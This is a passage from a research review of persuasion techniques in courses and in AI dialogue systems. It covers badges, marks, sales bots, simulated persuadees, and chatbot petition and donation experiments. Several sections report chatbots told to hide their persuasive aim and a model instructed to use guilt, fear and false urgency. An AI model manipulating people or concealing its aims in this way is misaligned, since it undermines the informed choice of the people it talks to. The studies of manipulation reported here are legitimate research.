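Choosing to compare oneself with better students is different from having the comparison imposed. *Beyond Up and Down*, a conference paper from April 2026, found that upward comparison predicted higher achievement among 1,574 middle-school pupils. This doesn't contradict the MOOC result. Ambitious pupils may compare themselves with the best in the class and also do well for other reasons. Rogers and Feller point out that people who seek out excellent work know it is excellent, so they are less likely to assume it is typical.

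Students seem to prefer appeals about only their own work. In *Constructing Compelling Persuasive Messages* (Orji, Gutierrez and Vassileva, 2024), university students rated messages encouraging them to use their course website. They found self-monitoring, or keeping track of one's own progress, the most persuasive, followed by commitment, with social comparison last.

The same three researchers then studied 185 students for *Motivation Profiles* (Orji, Gutierrez and Vassileva, 2025). They report that self-monitoring and commitment worked for all the students, while social comparison and competition worked only for those whose preferences they suited. Gender made no significant difference. Self-monitoring, commitment and competition were also linked to intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work for its own sake, but the summary of results lists no such link for social comparison. The link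 with competition is a little surprising, since a leaderboard looks like an external reward. Perhaps students who enjoy a subject also enjoy being tested in it. The study measured how receptive students were to each strategy, so it can't show that a leaderboard would make anyone more interested in biology.

If reactions vary this much, a system could try out different comparisons on each person. Gray, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Player Modeling via Multi-Armed Bandits*, designed such a program to encourage walking. Each day it showed a person four profiles of other walkers, and none, two or four of them had walked further than that person. It then recorded the person's steps and stated motivation, and gradually favoured whichever mixture had worked best. The program got a new result from each walker every day, but a student may get only two or three important grades in a term. A similar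 system for a course would therefore have to rely on daily clicks, and it might choose the chart that students most like to look at.

### Badges, reminders and marks

Courses can also reward students for taking part. The cheapest reward is a badge, a small picture on the student's profile. In *Engaging with Massive Online Courses*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2014) added badges to the discussion forum of a machine learning course with about 113,000 students. Students earned them by reaching set levels of posting, reading and voting.

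The forum received 32,200 posts, about twice as many as in either of the two earlier runs of the course. But enrolment had also nearly doubled, so posts per student rose only to 0.29, from 0.24 and 0.26 in the earlier runs. Much of the change came from a small group of frequent posters. This suggests that the badges mainly encouraged students who were already inclined to take part, although the students in this run may have been more active even without badges.

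The team also ran a randomised experiment in which all students could earn the same badges but saw them displayed in different ways. Making the badges more prominent increased activity on the forum. The most effective design showed students how close they were to their next badge, and displaying badges publicly beside people's names also had some effect. Because all students could earn badges, the experiment doesn't show how badges compare with no badges. The results fit the students' preference for tracking their progress over being compared with others.

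Anderson and colleagues give a good reason not to treat any single count of activity, such as forum posts, as a measure of learning. About a fifth of the students in the course mainly watched lectures and handed in little or nothing. Their grades were at or near zero, though many had spent hours on the material. Nearly 800 others handed in assignments but watched few lectures or none, probably because they had learned the subject elsewhere. Which group looks like the better students depends on whether you count lectures watched or assignments handed in.

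Some evidence suggests that bringing people to a forum can help them learn. *Does Social Interaction Improve Service Quality* (2015) describes two randomised experiments in a MOOC with 24,225 students. In one, the researchers encouraged randomly chosen students to visit the discussion board. Most of these students became more active there, completed more quizzes and got higher grades. The researchers used the random encouragement to estimate the effect of the forum itself, which works only if the encouragement affected results solely by getting students to use the forum. But a message about the forum may also have reminded students that they were taking a course.

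Marks motivate students more than badges do. In *Use of social networks to motivate computer-engineering students*, Guerrero and Jaume-i-Capó (2024) tried four ways of getting students at the University of the Balearic Islands to assess their own exercises against a list of criteria. The study, run around 2012, covered 482 students in 15 classes. The researchers randomly assigned an approach to each class, and every class heard at the start why self-assessment is useful.

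| Approach | Classes | Median share who did the self-assessment | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 4 | 37% | 17–42% |
| Two reminders in class | 3 | 51% | 50–78% |
| Private Facebook group | 4 | 65% | 50–75% |
| 10% added to the exercise mark | 4 | 84% | 79–93% |

All four classes with the extra mark did better than all 11 others. If the mark had made no difference, the chance of that would have been 1 in 1,365. The other comparisons are less certain, because each approach had only three or four classes, with different teachers and subjects. The Facebook group and the reminders did not differ significantly. In the Facebook group, students posted their self-assessments where classmates could see them, so the study can't separate the effect of a convenient tool from that of some social pressure.

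Like a discount, an extra mark gives students a new reason to do the task instead of changing how they see the reasons they already had, so it isn't really a persuasion strategy. It is still useful for comparison. Two reminders of about five minutes each raised the median by 14 points, and the extra mark raised it by 47.

Students got the 10% for completing the form, whether or not they judged their work honestly, so someone who wanted only the mark could have ticked the boxes in a minute. Guerrero and Jaume-i-Capó did not test whether students in any of the classes understood the subject better afterwards, or whether those who had received the mark would assess themselves again without it.

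## Dialogue systems built to choose persuasion strategies

A dialogue system has to decide what to say after every reply. Developers have built systems that learn this by trial and error, imitate human sellers, or have a language model pick from a list of strategies. Many developers tested their systems on simulated users, so it is often unclear whether the systems would persuade real people.

### A camera seller rewarded for satisfaction

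Hiraoka and colleagues built their system from the 34 recorded camera sales. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. The reward at each turn was

reward = (satisfaction + persuasion success + naturalness) ÷ 3.

Satisfaction is the customer's rating, rescaled from 0 to 1. Persuasion success is 1 if the customer buys camera A and 0 otherwise. Naturalness is the probability of the latest exchange given the one before it, estimated from the recordings.

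The team calls the system cooperative because it earns reward for meeting the customer's goal as well as the seller's. But the reward is an average, so success on one goal can make up for failure on the other. Leaving naturalness aside, the system earns 1/3 whether a fully satisfied customer buys camera B or a completely dissatisfied one buys camera A. Multiplying the two scores would have given zero in both cases.

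Reinforcement learning takes thousands of conversations, so the program practised 10,000 times on a simulated customer, a small statistical model fitted to the recordings. The model predicted only what type of move the customer would make next and whether the customer now believed that a camera met their main concern. It didn't simulate satisfaction ratings or purchases, so the team estimated both from features that had predicted them in the recordings, such as the number of questions and the length of the conversation. The doubts about those correlations therefore apply to the reward too, and the program could earn it by prolonging conversations even if that would not sell cameras.

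One turn from the later test with people shows how the policy worked. The program had 13 possible moves, most of which were a speech act with optional praise or criticism of a camera. It had just praised camera B's zoom, and the customer replied that B sounded good. The hidden operator entered this as an answer. The program updated its record of the conversation, including its estimate of which cameras met the customer's main concern, and searched for the moves with the highest expected future reward. It praised B again, then praised A, and then gave the customer the turn. The operator worded the praise of A by saying that it had almost the same parts as a single-lens camera but cost less. Successful human sellers had also tended to recommend B while praising A, but the program had an advantage over them because it was given the customer's initial camera preference.

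Thirteen people each talked to four versions of the seller. One chose moves at random, one had learned without using praise or criticism, one had learned with all 13 moves, and one had its moves chosen by a researcher. The version that learned with all 13 moves earned more reward than the random one and the one without praise or criticism, and almost as much as the one run by the researcher. This result is encouraging, but the researcher was not a hard seller to match, having studied camera sales for about a year without ever working in sales. With 13 customers, one extra sale raises the success rate by nearly 8 percentage points.

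The version without praise or criticism clearly beat random moves in simulation, but with people it did no better than random. The simulation also overestimated satisfaction and underestimated sales, especially for the full version. Because the errors went in both directions, lowering all the simulated results would not have corrected them.

Hiraoka and colleagues later built a text version that needed no operator. They also rescaled the three parts of the reward to vary equally, because naturalness had varied so little that it barely affected the program's choices. In another test with 13 people, the four versions ranked in much the same order. Users marked about 77% of the full version's replies as correct, compared with about 70% for the random version, so much of this accuracy comes from the example sentences from real sellers.

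### An earphone seller trained on customers' ratings

Hentona and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 by training it further on their 109 earphone chats. In two of their three versions, each of the seller's messages had tags showing whether the customer had marked it positive, neutral or negative for each kind of willingness. The developers could then request a message with particular tags.

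Forty-eight new people chatted with all three versions, and with the newer GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, in random order. The published success rates correspond to these counts:

| Seller | Training chats | Positive tags requested | Purchase intention rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, baseline | 63 successful ones | None | 11 of 48 (23%) |
| GPT-3.5 with willingness | All 109 | All three, throughout | 16 of 48 (33%) |
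| GPT-3.5 with willingness and stages | All 109 | Continuing the chat in turns 1–3, giving information in turns 4–6, accepting the goal from turn 7 | 21 of 48 (44%) |
| GPT-4o | None | None | 28 of 48 (58%) |

Hentona and colleagues conclude that the willingness tags helped and that matching them to the stage of the conversation helped further. Each gain is only five people, which could easily be chance. The full difference between 11 and 21 is more convincing, but the baseline also had fewer chats to learn from, so the tags may not explain all of it.

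Another explanation is that the better versions made more sense, since a customer may lose interest in earphones when the seller's messages are incoherent, whatever its strategy. When one customer asked how the products differed, the seller replied that the willingness to continue the dialogue was increasing, which looks like a training tag that had leaked into the conversation. Two annotators read ten chats from each system and looked for messages with no clear purpose. Seven of the baseline's chats had at least one, compared with six for the system with willingness tags, three for the system with tags and stages, and one for GPT-4o.

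GPT-4o's result suggests that a more capable model mattered more than the labels. Its 58% rate matched that of the experienced human sellers in the original chats, though with different customers. Its chats averaged 5.8 turns, so a typical one ended before the staged version would have started its closing stage. Customers' willingness was also fairly low at the end of GPT-4o's chats, which doesn't fit well with the advice that a seller should build up to a strong close. Hentona and colleagues suggest that training GPT-4o to close better might help, but they didn't test this.

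### Choosing from a list of 31 strategies

Song and Wang (2024), in *Would You Like to Make a Donation?*, used the PersuasionForGood conversations to train one program to choose a strategy and another to write the message. The first chose the same strategy as the human persuader 46.4% of the time, which isn't necessarily bad, since several strategies may suit the same moment. The test of persuasiveness was much weaker, because nobody asked people to donate. A third program predicted the donation from the persuader's words alone. Its mean squared error was 0.176, worse than the 0.166 from guessing the average donation for everyone. Its predictions suggested that the system was nearly as persuasive as people, but such inaccurate predictions give no good reason to believe that.

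In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o both to choose the strategy and to write the reply. They expanded the ten donation labels to 31 strategies from social psychology, behavioural economics and communication theory. The additions include scarcity, time pressure and door-in-the-face, which is making a large request that the persuadee will probably refuse and then a smaller one. The prompt contained some facts about the charity, the list of strategies and the conversation so far. For each reply, GPT-4o had to analyse the situation, name the most suitable strategy and write one short sentence using it.

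GPT-4o also played the persuadees. Each had a starting attitude, from very keen to firmly opposed, and a description based on one of 300 real participants, with details such as age, religion and personality. After every turn, a smaller model played the same persuadee and answered ten times whether it would donate. The conversation counted as a success if most of the ten answers were yes after any turn, up to the tenth.

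The researchers ran the test in Japanese and again in English. The table compares the version that had only the names of the ten donation labels with the version that had all 31 strategies and a description of each:

| Starting attitude | Persuadees | Japanese, 10 labels | Japanese, 31 strategies | English, 10 labels | English, 31 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very keen | 73 | 72 | 73 | 70 | 73 |
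| Keen | 56 | 56 | 53 | 51 | 53 |
| Undecided | 56 | 45 | 50 | 14 | 20 |
| Reluctant | 53 | 34 | 43 | 13 | 21 |
| Opposed | 62 | 21 | 31 | 6 | 14 |
| All | 300 | 228 (76%) | 250 (83%) | 154 (51%) | 181 (60%) |

Without any list, GPT-4o had a success rate of 55% in Japanese and 44% in English. The longer list with descriptions did best in both languages, but its advantage over the ten labels could come from the extra strategies or from the descriptions. With names alone, the longer list succeeded 249 times in Japanese, almost as often as with descriptions. In English it succeeded 153 times, one fewer than the ten labels. Adding more strategies without describing them therefore helped only in Japanese.

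The new strategies can't have contributed much directly, because GPT-4o seldom chose them. In the Japanese test, almost nine in ten messages from the best version used strategies that the original ten labels already covered. Emotional appeals and foot-in-the-door made up nearly half of all messages, and reciprocity didn't appear. The list may have worked mainly by changing how GPT-4o used familiar appeals. For example, emotional appeals fell from 49% of messages with the ten labels to 25% with the new list.

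### Reluctant and willing persuadees

Nozue and colleagues emphasise that the longer list helped most with people who didn't want to give. In Japanese, it raised the number of successes among opposed persuadees from 21 to 31 out of 62. But nearly all the keen persuadees agreed to donate whichever version they talked to, so a better list could hardly have raised their success rate. The study measured whether people agreed to donate, not how much, so it would have missed any strategy that got willing donors to give more.

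The same ceiling makes it hard to say which strategy suits willing people. In English, no strategy stood out among people who had reacted positively, though foot-in-the-door did fairly well. Nozue and colleagues note that asking a willing donor for a small sum may waste a chance to get a larger sum. Reluctant people in the Japanese test responded best to credibility appeals, questions about whether they knew the charity, and appeals to consistency, which is close to Cialdini's commitment. Among opposed people in English, no strategy raised the intention to donate in more than 10% of cases.

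These figures for single strategies have the same weakness as the human recordings, because GPT-4o chose each strategy in response to the conversation. For example, a question about the charity will usually come near the start, when a reluctant persuadee has the most room to become more willing. A simulation could easily avoid this problem by copying a conversation at one point and continuing each copy with a different strategy.

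Human readers did prefer the longer list. Two annotators each compared 300 pairs of Japanese conversations, and they found the version with 31 strategies more persuasive 72.5% of the time and the version with ten labels more persuasive 18.7% of the time. They were judging how persuasive the conversations looked and were not asked for money themselves. Their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.375), and they came from the university and company that developed the system. They rated its conversations 3.73 out of 5 for realism, with lower marks when it pushed suggestions without much empathy.

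In a second test, language models both wrote and judged the replies. OpenAI's o3 compared single replies in 1,000 invented situations from DailyPersuasion. It preferred replies based on the longer list in 35% of cases and those based on the ten labels in 26%, and called the rest ties. In opening messages, however, the longer list lost 48% of the time and won only 24%. Its replies usually opened with a question, while the ten-label replies started persuading immediately. Because o3 saw only one message from each version, it couldn't assess whether the answer to that question would have been useful later.

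### What simulated persuadees can establish

Simulated persuadees are cheap to use, and researchers can test several systems on the same persuadee from exactly the same starting point, which is impossible with people. Simulations help researchers find faults such as repetition and choose which versions to test with people. They can show what persuades people only to the extent that they react like people.

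Nozue and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. Switching from Japanese to English cut the best version's success rate from 83% to 60%, a much larger difference than the one between the two lists in either language. The researchers tried telling the persuadees to resist, but dropped the instruction because the replies became repetitive. The same model played both sides of the conversation, and it might be unusually easy to persuade with arguments in its own style.

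Simulated users are often easier to deal with than real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service programs succeeded with 63.6% of real people but with up to 77.8% of simulated ones. If simulation inflated every strategy's success rate equally, the strategies would still be ranked correctly.

Evidence from real sales suggests that they don't benefit equally. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, with payment records showing who had bought. A language model read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Another model classified both that message and the real one. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy", while the simulated customer asked how much the service cost.

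Among people who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance and 21.9% seemed to show that the person was considering a purchase. In the simulated messages, the shares were 13.5% and 40.1%. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering a purchase, compared with 45% of real ones, but after a neutral question the shares were almost the same (5% and 4%). A developer comparing the two tactics in simulation would therefore overrate the pitch. A model classified the messages, and the customers were all parents seeking matches for their children, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere.

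When Chen told the simulated customer that it might be bored or impatient, the average error almost disappeared. But the simulation now made eventual buyers too resistant, and it still made non-buyers slightly too interested. The instruction lowered interest overall but did not help the simulation predict more accurately who would lose interest.

Language models may also misjudge particular appeals. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found only slight agreement between models and people about which arguments change minds (kappa 0.08 to 0.18). The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility. This is a reason to be wary of the finding that credibility appeals work on reluctant donors, because that finding came entirely from simulated donors.

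Some simulated users behave more like real people than others. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), one GPT model adjusted its objections far less than real users did when an assistant challenged them, but another GPT model and two Claude models came closer. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had the same AI persuader debate five people, in 50 conversations, and simulated versions of those people. The average persuasion scores were similar, at 4.94 with people and 4.77 with the simulations on a nine-point scale, but the correlation between scores for matched conversations was only about 0.45. A simulation can therefore get the average right while often being wrong about which conversations succeed. These scores also came from a language model, so the comparison doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

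Even a simulated donor that perfectly imitated what people say wouldn't show whether they would give what they promised. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to predict the choices of 42 people in a game of cooperation. When players announced a choice before making it, the models predicted, on average, a 69% chance that they would keep their word, but only 40% did. Playing this game isn't the same as donating, but more than a third of the people who promised money in PersuasionForGood gave nothing. Nozue and colleagues' simulated donors had no money to give, so their 83% is the rate at which they promised to donate.

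Developers don't always check for these problems. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes a donation persuader trained with simulated users. Three annotators checked the simulation by reading conversations and guessing whether a human or a simulator had taken part. This tests whether the simulated user sounds human, but not whether it would refuse when a person would. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) uses simulated persuadees to train a policy, as Hiraoka and colleagues did in 2014. Modern simulations are far more fluent, but a policy trained on simulated customers who respond too well to sales pitches will probably learn to pitch too much. Detecting this requires tests with real people who can refuse, and researchers have since tested newer models on thousands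 of people.

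## A randomised test of eight strategies for getting people to act

In two experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to get people in the UK to sign real petitions. The researchers assigned the strategies at random, so a strategy couldn't look effective just because persuaders had used it on people who were already willing to sign. All eight strategies got many more people to sign, though the one that changed opinions most produced the fewest signatures. Most of the differences between strategies were small.

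### Real petitions and a chat about fluoride

Participants first rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. They then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a language model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. Afterwards they rated both again, and a window opened in which they could sign by entering their name and email address. The software passed these details to the petition's website.

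About a fifth of the participants were in a control group. They chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as fluoride or recycling, and then had the same chance to sign.

Each experiment used eight petitions, six of which appeared in both. The petitions included calls to protect trees, end the suffering of mother pigs, restrict facial recognition and let asylum seekers work. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults, so about 3,200 people seem to have taken part in both.

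The first experiment ran in September 2025 with 8,000 people and five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some models were told to give information about the petition or the organisation, while others received a random prompt from a pool of 200. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points, or about one extra signature for every eight people. Participants could also give the organisation any part of a 50p to £4 bonus, but donations rose only slightly.

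The second experiment, in March 2026, compared the eight strategies with 9,950 participants and four models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, or about one extra signature for every five people. With groups this large, chance could shift that figure by only two or three points. Only 2.9% of people dropped out after being randomly assigned, and the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between strategies.

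The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points may not be due to better strategies, because the researchers had also changed two petitions and some of the models. They report that all eight strategies outperformed the one that works best for changing attitudes. The eight include giving information about the issue, so the researchers are presumably comparing them with the information prompts in the first experiment. If so, the comparison is between two experiments, and people were not randomly assigned to one or the other.

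The control group also had no conversation about the petition, so some of the 19.7 points may come from hearing what the petition was for, which a leaflet could have explained. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports separate experiments with a stricter comparison. Some participants talked to a model that argued one side of a policy question, while others read cards with one-sided arguments. More people were willing to sign a petition after the conversation than after the cards, so a chatbot probably adds something beyond the information itself.

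### What the chatbots had to do

The researchers took the strategies from work in psychology and political science. Each chatbot received the same general instructions to win a signature, followed by a description of its strategy. These are the eight, with invented examples for the petition about trees:

- Emotional activation means arousing empathy and moral outrage with vivid images. "Picture a wood that has stood for six hundred years, and then the morning the diggers arrive."
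- Implementation intentions are concrete plans for when, where and how to act. "When the petition opens after this chat, will you fill it in straight away?"
- Identity labelling means describing the person as someone who acts on their values. "You sound like someone who does something about the things you care about."
- Commitment escalation leads the person through a series of increasingly specific statements, from a shared value to a pledge. "You've said old woods matter to you. Do they deserve legal protection? Then will you sign for it?"
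- Anticipated regret means getting the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing. "If the wood were gone next year, would you wish you had signed?"
- Issue information consists of facts, evidence and expert findings about the problem. "Ancient woodland covers only a small part of the country."
- Impact information is evidence of what one person's action achieves. "A petition like this one led the council to change its plans."
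- In the combined strategy, the chatbot received descriptions of all the others and could use any of them, or none.

Only commitment escalation closely matches one of Cialdini's six principles. It resembles foot-in-the-door, except that the early steps are statements of belief instead of small favours. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reciprocity, scarcity, authority, liking or consensus.

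### A narrow spread

The researchers' figures for four of the strategies, together with the overall average, imply that the other four averaged about 19 points:

| Strategy | Increase in signing over the control group |
|---|---|
| Combined | 23.7 points |
| Implementation intentions | 21.2 points |
| Commitment escalation | 20.6 points |
| Emotional activation, identity labelling, anticipated regret and impact information | about 19 points on average |
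| Issue information | 16.2 points |

The weakest strategy, issue information, was about two-thirds as effective as the strongest, the combined strategy. In a thousand conversations, issue information would bring in 162 extra signatures and the combined strategy 237. The difference would matter to a large campaign, but the campaign would gain much more from having the conversations at all than from choosing the right strategy.

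Much of the ranking could also be chance. Each strategy had about 1,000 participants, so two equally good strategies could easily differ by up to four points. If all seven single strategies were equally good, the best and worst would still differ by about four points on average. The actual difference, between implementation intentions and issue information, was five points. The 7.5-point gap between the combined strategy and issue information is too large to be chance, but the data can't establish whether implementation intentions beat commitment, or whether the combined strategy beats implementation intentions.

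Implementation intentions are a slightly odd choice for this task. Psychologists developed them to help people who mean to do something later but forget or put it off, whereas these participants could sign within minutes. Someone who plans to sign as soon as the window opens has more or less agreed to sign, so the strategy may have worked much like commitment escalation. That would explain why the two results are so close.

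The combined strategy succeeded, whereas Kaptein and Duplinsky found that combined appeals attracted fewer clicks. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the chatbot, unlike an advertisement, could pick one appeal that suited the person and try another if it failed. The result supports giving a capable model a choice of strategies, but it doesn't show that using several appeals at once helps, or which appeals worked. Looking for the best appeal within those conversations would again run into the problem of reverse causation, because the chatbot chose its appeals in response to what people said.

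Akbulut and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the choice of strategy matters less than one might expect. They gave one version of their model only a goal, and told another to pursue the same goal with manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the policy conversations, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of the second version's replies and 8.8% of the first's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their views, agreed to sign a petition or donated. The manipulative instructions had more effect on some beliefs about investments and food supplements, so this result may not hold for every subject.

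Conversations in which the model used guilt or fear tended to be less successful, as did those with guilt in PersuasionForGood. But here too, the model may have turned to guilt after people resisted. Hackenburg and Hewitt's team avoided this problem by assigning anticipated regret at random, and found that it made people more likely to sign. Imagining one's own regret is gentler than being accused of heartlessness, though, so harsher guilt appeals may still make persuasion less successful.

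Small differences between strategies are normal in persuasion research. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices a persuader might face, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. The typical difference between two options was a correlation of about 0.10. When roughly half of people comply, that corresponds to a gap of about 10 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst of the eight strategies.

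For 28 of the 30 choices, the option that was better on average could plausibly do worse in the next study. Specifying the audience or the type of message hardly helped. Two of the more promising options were telling people they are free to refuse, which should reduce reactance, and saying that even a tiny contribution would help. Both might still fail in a new study, though probably not often.

O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that two messages can both be very effective and differ very little in their effects. The small differences between the strategies in the petition experiment therefore don't mean that the strategies were weak.

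### Opinions changed most where signing rose least

The researchers measured each condition's effect on both attitudes and signing, to check whether the conversations that changed minds also got people to act. They found no evidence of a correlation between the two effects in either experiment. In the second experiment, issue information had the largest effect on attitudes and the smallest on signing.

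The result for attitudes was expected. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that the right prompt could make a model up to 27% better at changing political attitudes, largely by getting it to use more information. If attitudes predicted action well, the same kind of prompt should have won the most signatures.

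However, the finding of no correlation rests on very few data points, because each condition contributes only one, even though thousands of people took part. The first experiment had 15 conditions, presumably the five models combined with three types of prompt, and the second had eight. To be statistically significant by a conventional test, a correlation must reach about 0.51 with 15 points and about 0.71 with eight. If the true correlation were 0.4, which would make attitudes a fairly useful guide to action, it would probably not have been significant in either experiment.

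Chance variation in the effects makes a correlation even harder to find, because noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. If all eight strategies were equally good, their measured effects on signing would still have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The actual figure appears to be only a little over 2 points, so much of the variation may be noise.

The result also concerns only the differences between persuasive conversations. Compared with a chat about fluoride, these conversations raised both support and signing. Adding the control group as a data point with zero effect on both measures would probably produce a strong positive correlation between the two. The result is therefore compatible with the common view that a conversation that changes nobody's opinion will usually get few signatures.

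There is strong evidence on the other side. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared the effects of 22 kinds of message variation across 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. On this evidence, a designer can find out which of two messages will get more people to act by asking people what they intend to do.

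The two results conflict less than they seem to. The petition experiments measured support for a cause, and a person can support a cause without intending to sign anything. O'Keefe also covered a much wider range of messages, many of which were probably leaflets or advertisements rather than conversations. But his evidence is a good reason not to conclude from two experiments that attitudes and actions are generally unrelated. The safer conclusion is that the best strategy for changing opinions may not be the best for getting signatures, so a test of how well a strategy gets signatures should count them directly.

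The evidence that issue information produced fewer signatures is stronger than the evidence for the lack of a correlation, because the researchers had planned to compare the information strategies with the rest. Issue information came about four points below the average of the other seven strategies, which is more than chance would usually produce. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, so facts are still useful to a campaigner.

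This result doesn't fit well with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that people act more often on attitudes they formed through careful thought. People may have been impressed by the amount of information without examining it carefully, like the students who counted arguments. Or the information may have mostly changed the opinions of people who were never likely to sign.

### People who already agreed

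The researchers favour the second explanation. They found that attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. They think changing a person's mind and getting them to act are separate processes that affect different people.

Someone who moves from 2 to 4 on the seven-point support scale after reading some facts about facial recognition has changed their opinion a lot, but 4 is the midpoint, and people rarely sign petitions they feel neutral about. Someone who starts at 7 can't move any higher, but they may never have seen the petition, and a chatbot that asks them to sign can turn their support into a signature without changing their opinion.

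If this is right, information about the issue brings in few signatures because supporters already agree with the cause. They would need a reason to act now, which planning or commitment may provide.

This explanation has stronger evidence behind it than the correlation, because the researchers could compare thousands of individuals instead of a handful of conditions. But they couldn't assign prior support at random. People who already support a petition may also know more about the subject, trust campaigners more or have signed similar petitions before, and any of these could make them easier to persuade to act.

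Measuring the effects in percentage points may also exaggerate the contrast between supporters and non-supporters. Percentage-point gains tend to be small when very few people would act without persuasion. Suppose that 5% of non-supporters and 40% of supporters would sign without any persuasion, and that a conversation multiplies the odds of signing by 2.5 in both groups. Signing would rise to about 12% among non-supporters and 62.5% among supporters, gains of roughly 7 and 22.5 points, even though the odds ratio is the same for both groups. A campaign that wants signatures would still do better to talk to supporters.

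A ceiling similarly limits the attitude results. The scale stops at 7, so it can't show whether supporters who already score 7 have become more convinced, and the experiment may understate what information does for people who already agree. Attitudes and actions might therefore seem to change in different people partly because the two measures have room to record change in different people. That would weaken the claim that two distinct psychological processes are at work, but it wouldn't change the practical advice about whom to approach.

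Prior support also differs from engagement in the conversation. The researchers measured support beforehand, whereas Petrova and colleagues averaged interest over whole conversations. But a support rating doesn't show how much a person cares about the issue, because someone can rate their support for protecting trees 6 out of 7 and still seldom think about trees.

### A signature costs very little

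Signing was free, took a few seconds and meant giving up only some privacy. People who have just spent several minutes discussing a petition may also sign out of politeness, or because they think the researchers want them to. The chatbots hid their aim, but someone who has just read several messages in favour of a petition can probably guess it.

The small rise in donations in the first experiment suggests that persuasion gets harder when people have to pay. The second experiment also involved money, but it cost participants nothing to direct 25p to the organisation, to the charity evaluator GiveWell or to neither. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar difference in their policy conversations. Their model made people more willing to sign a petition, but participants who talked to the model did not donate significantly more or less from their bonuses than those who read the cards.

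People can also find a chatbot convincing without changing their decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided about a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the AI as more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. The chatbots gave advice and were not instructed to raise money, so the result doesn't contradict the petition experiments. It does suggest that ratings of how convincing a chatbot seems may not predict what people will do.

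The researchers also paid everyone to take part, which gave them a reason to read the messages and reply. Outside a study, many people would close the window after the first line. The UK AI Security Institute, whose research board approved the experiments, says it is unclear whether people would have such conversations voluntarily. The estimate of one extra signature for every five people therefore applies to those who stay and talk. If one person in ten did so, and the effect on them were the same, a campaign would have to approach about fifty people for each extra signature. Those who stayed might well already support the cause, which could make the effect on them larger.

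The test also covered a limited range of causes, since most of the petitions were political and all came from campaigning organisations or charities. Planning and commitment might also help a student hand in coursework, but signing a petition is a single act, while a course takes months of effort. Shoppers have to spend money and compare products, so facts about a product might matter more to them than facts about facial recognition did to people deciding whether to sign.

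A signature also doesn't show that someone will act again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe a later experiment with real donations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The chatbot's effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable about four and a half months later.

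## Chatbots and professional fundraisers asking for real donations

In a 2020 follow-up to PersuasionForGood, Shi and colleagues had 790 people on Mechanical Turk talk to a chatbot about Save the Children, then privately decide how much of their $2 payment to donate. The chatbot followed a script, asking up to four questions before appealing for donations in sentences taken from the human persuaders. When someone agreed to donate, it asked whether they would consider giving more. In one published conversation, a parent of two who had offered $1 then doubled it.

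Forty-five per cent of these participants donated, compared with 54% in the human conversations. The gap is weak evidence about bots in general, because the payments and participants also differed and the program misread about one in six messages when the team tested it.

### Who people thought they were talking to

Half the participants saw the name "Jessie" beside each of the bot's messages, and half saw "Jessie (bot)". The label hardly affected whether they thought they were talking to a person. About 36% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)" thought so, as did 34% of those who saw only "Jessie".

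People who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate, with an odds ratio of about 1.55. But the researchers couldn't assign that belief at random. One participant concluded that Jessie was a bot because it wouldn't accept an answer and kept asking. An exchange like that both reveals that Jessie is a bot and annoys people, so it could produce the association even if nobody minded giving to a machine.

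Shi and colleagues then looked only at participants who believed the label they saw. Among them, the "Jessie (bot)" label was associated with fewer donations (an odds ratio of about 0.59). This comparison is no longer randomised, because it includes only the third of the human-label group who found Jessie convincingly human and the two-thirds of the bot-label group who didn't.

The team assigned the bot's opening questions at random. Participants got personal questions, such as whether they had children, questions about charities, both kinds or neither. Overall, the questions made no significant difference to giving. Personal questions seemed to help only when people thought Jessie was human. People may well find "Do you have kids?" friendly when a stranger asks it but intrusive when a program does. However, one participant gave that question as a reason for thinking Jessie was human, so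 the questions may have influenced the belief as well as the donation.

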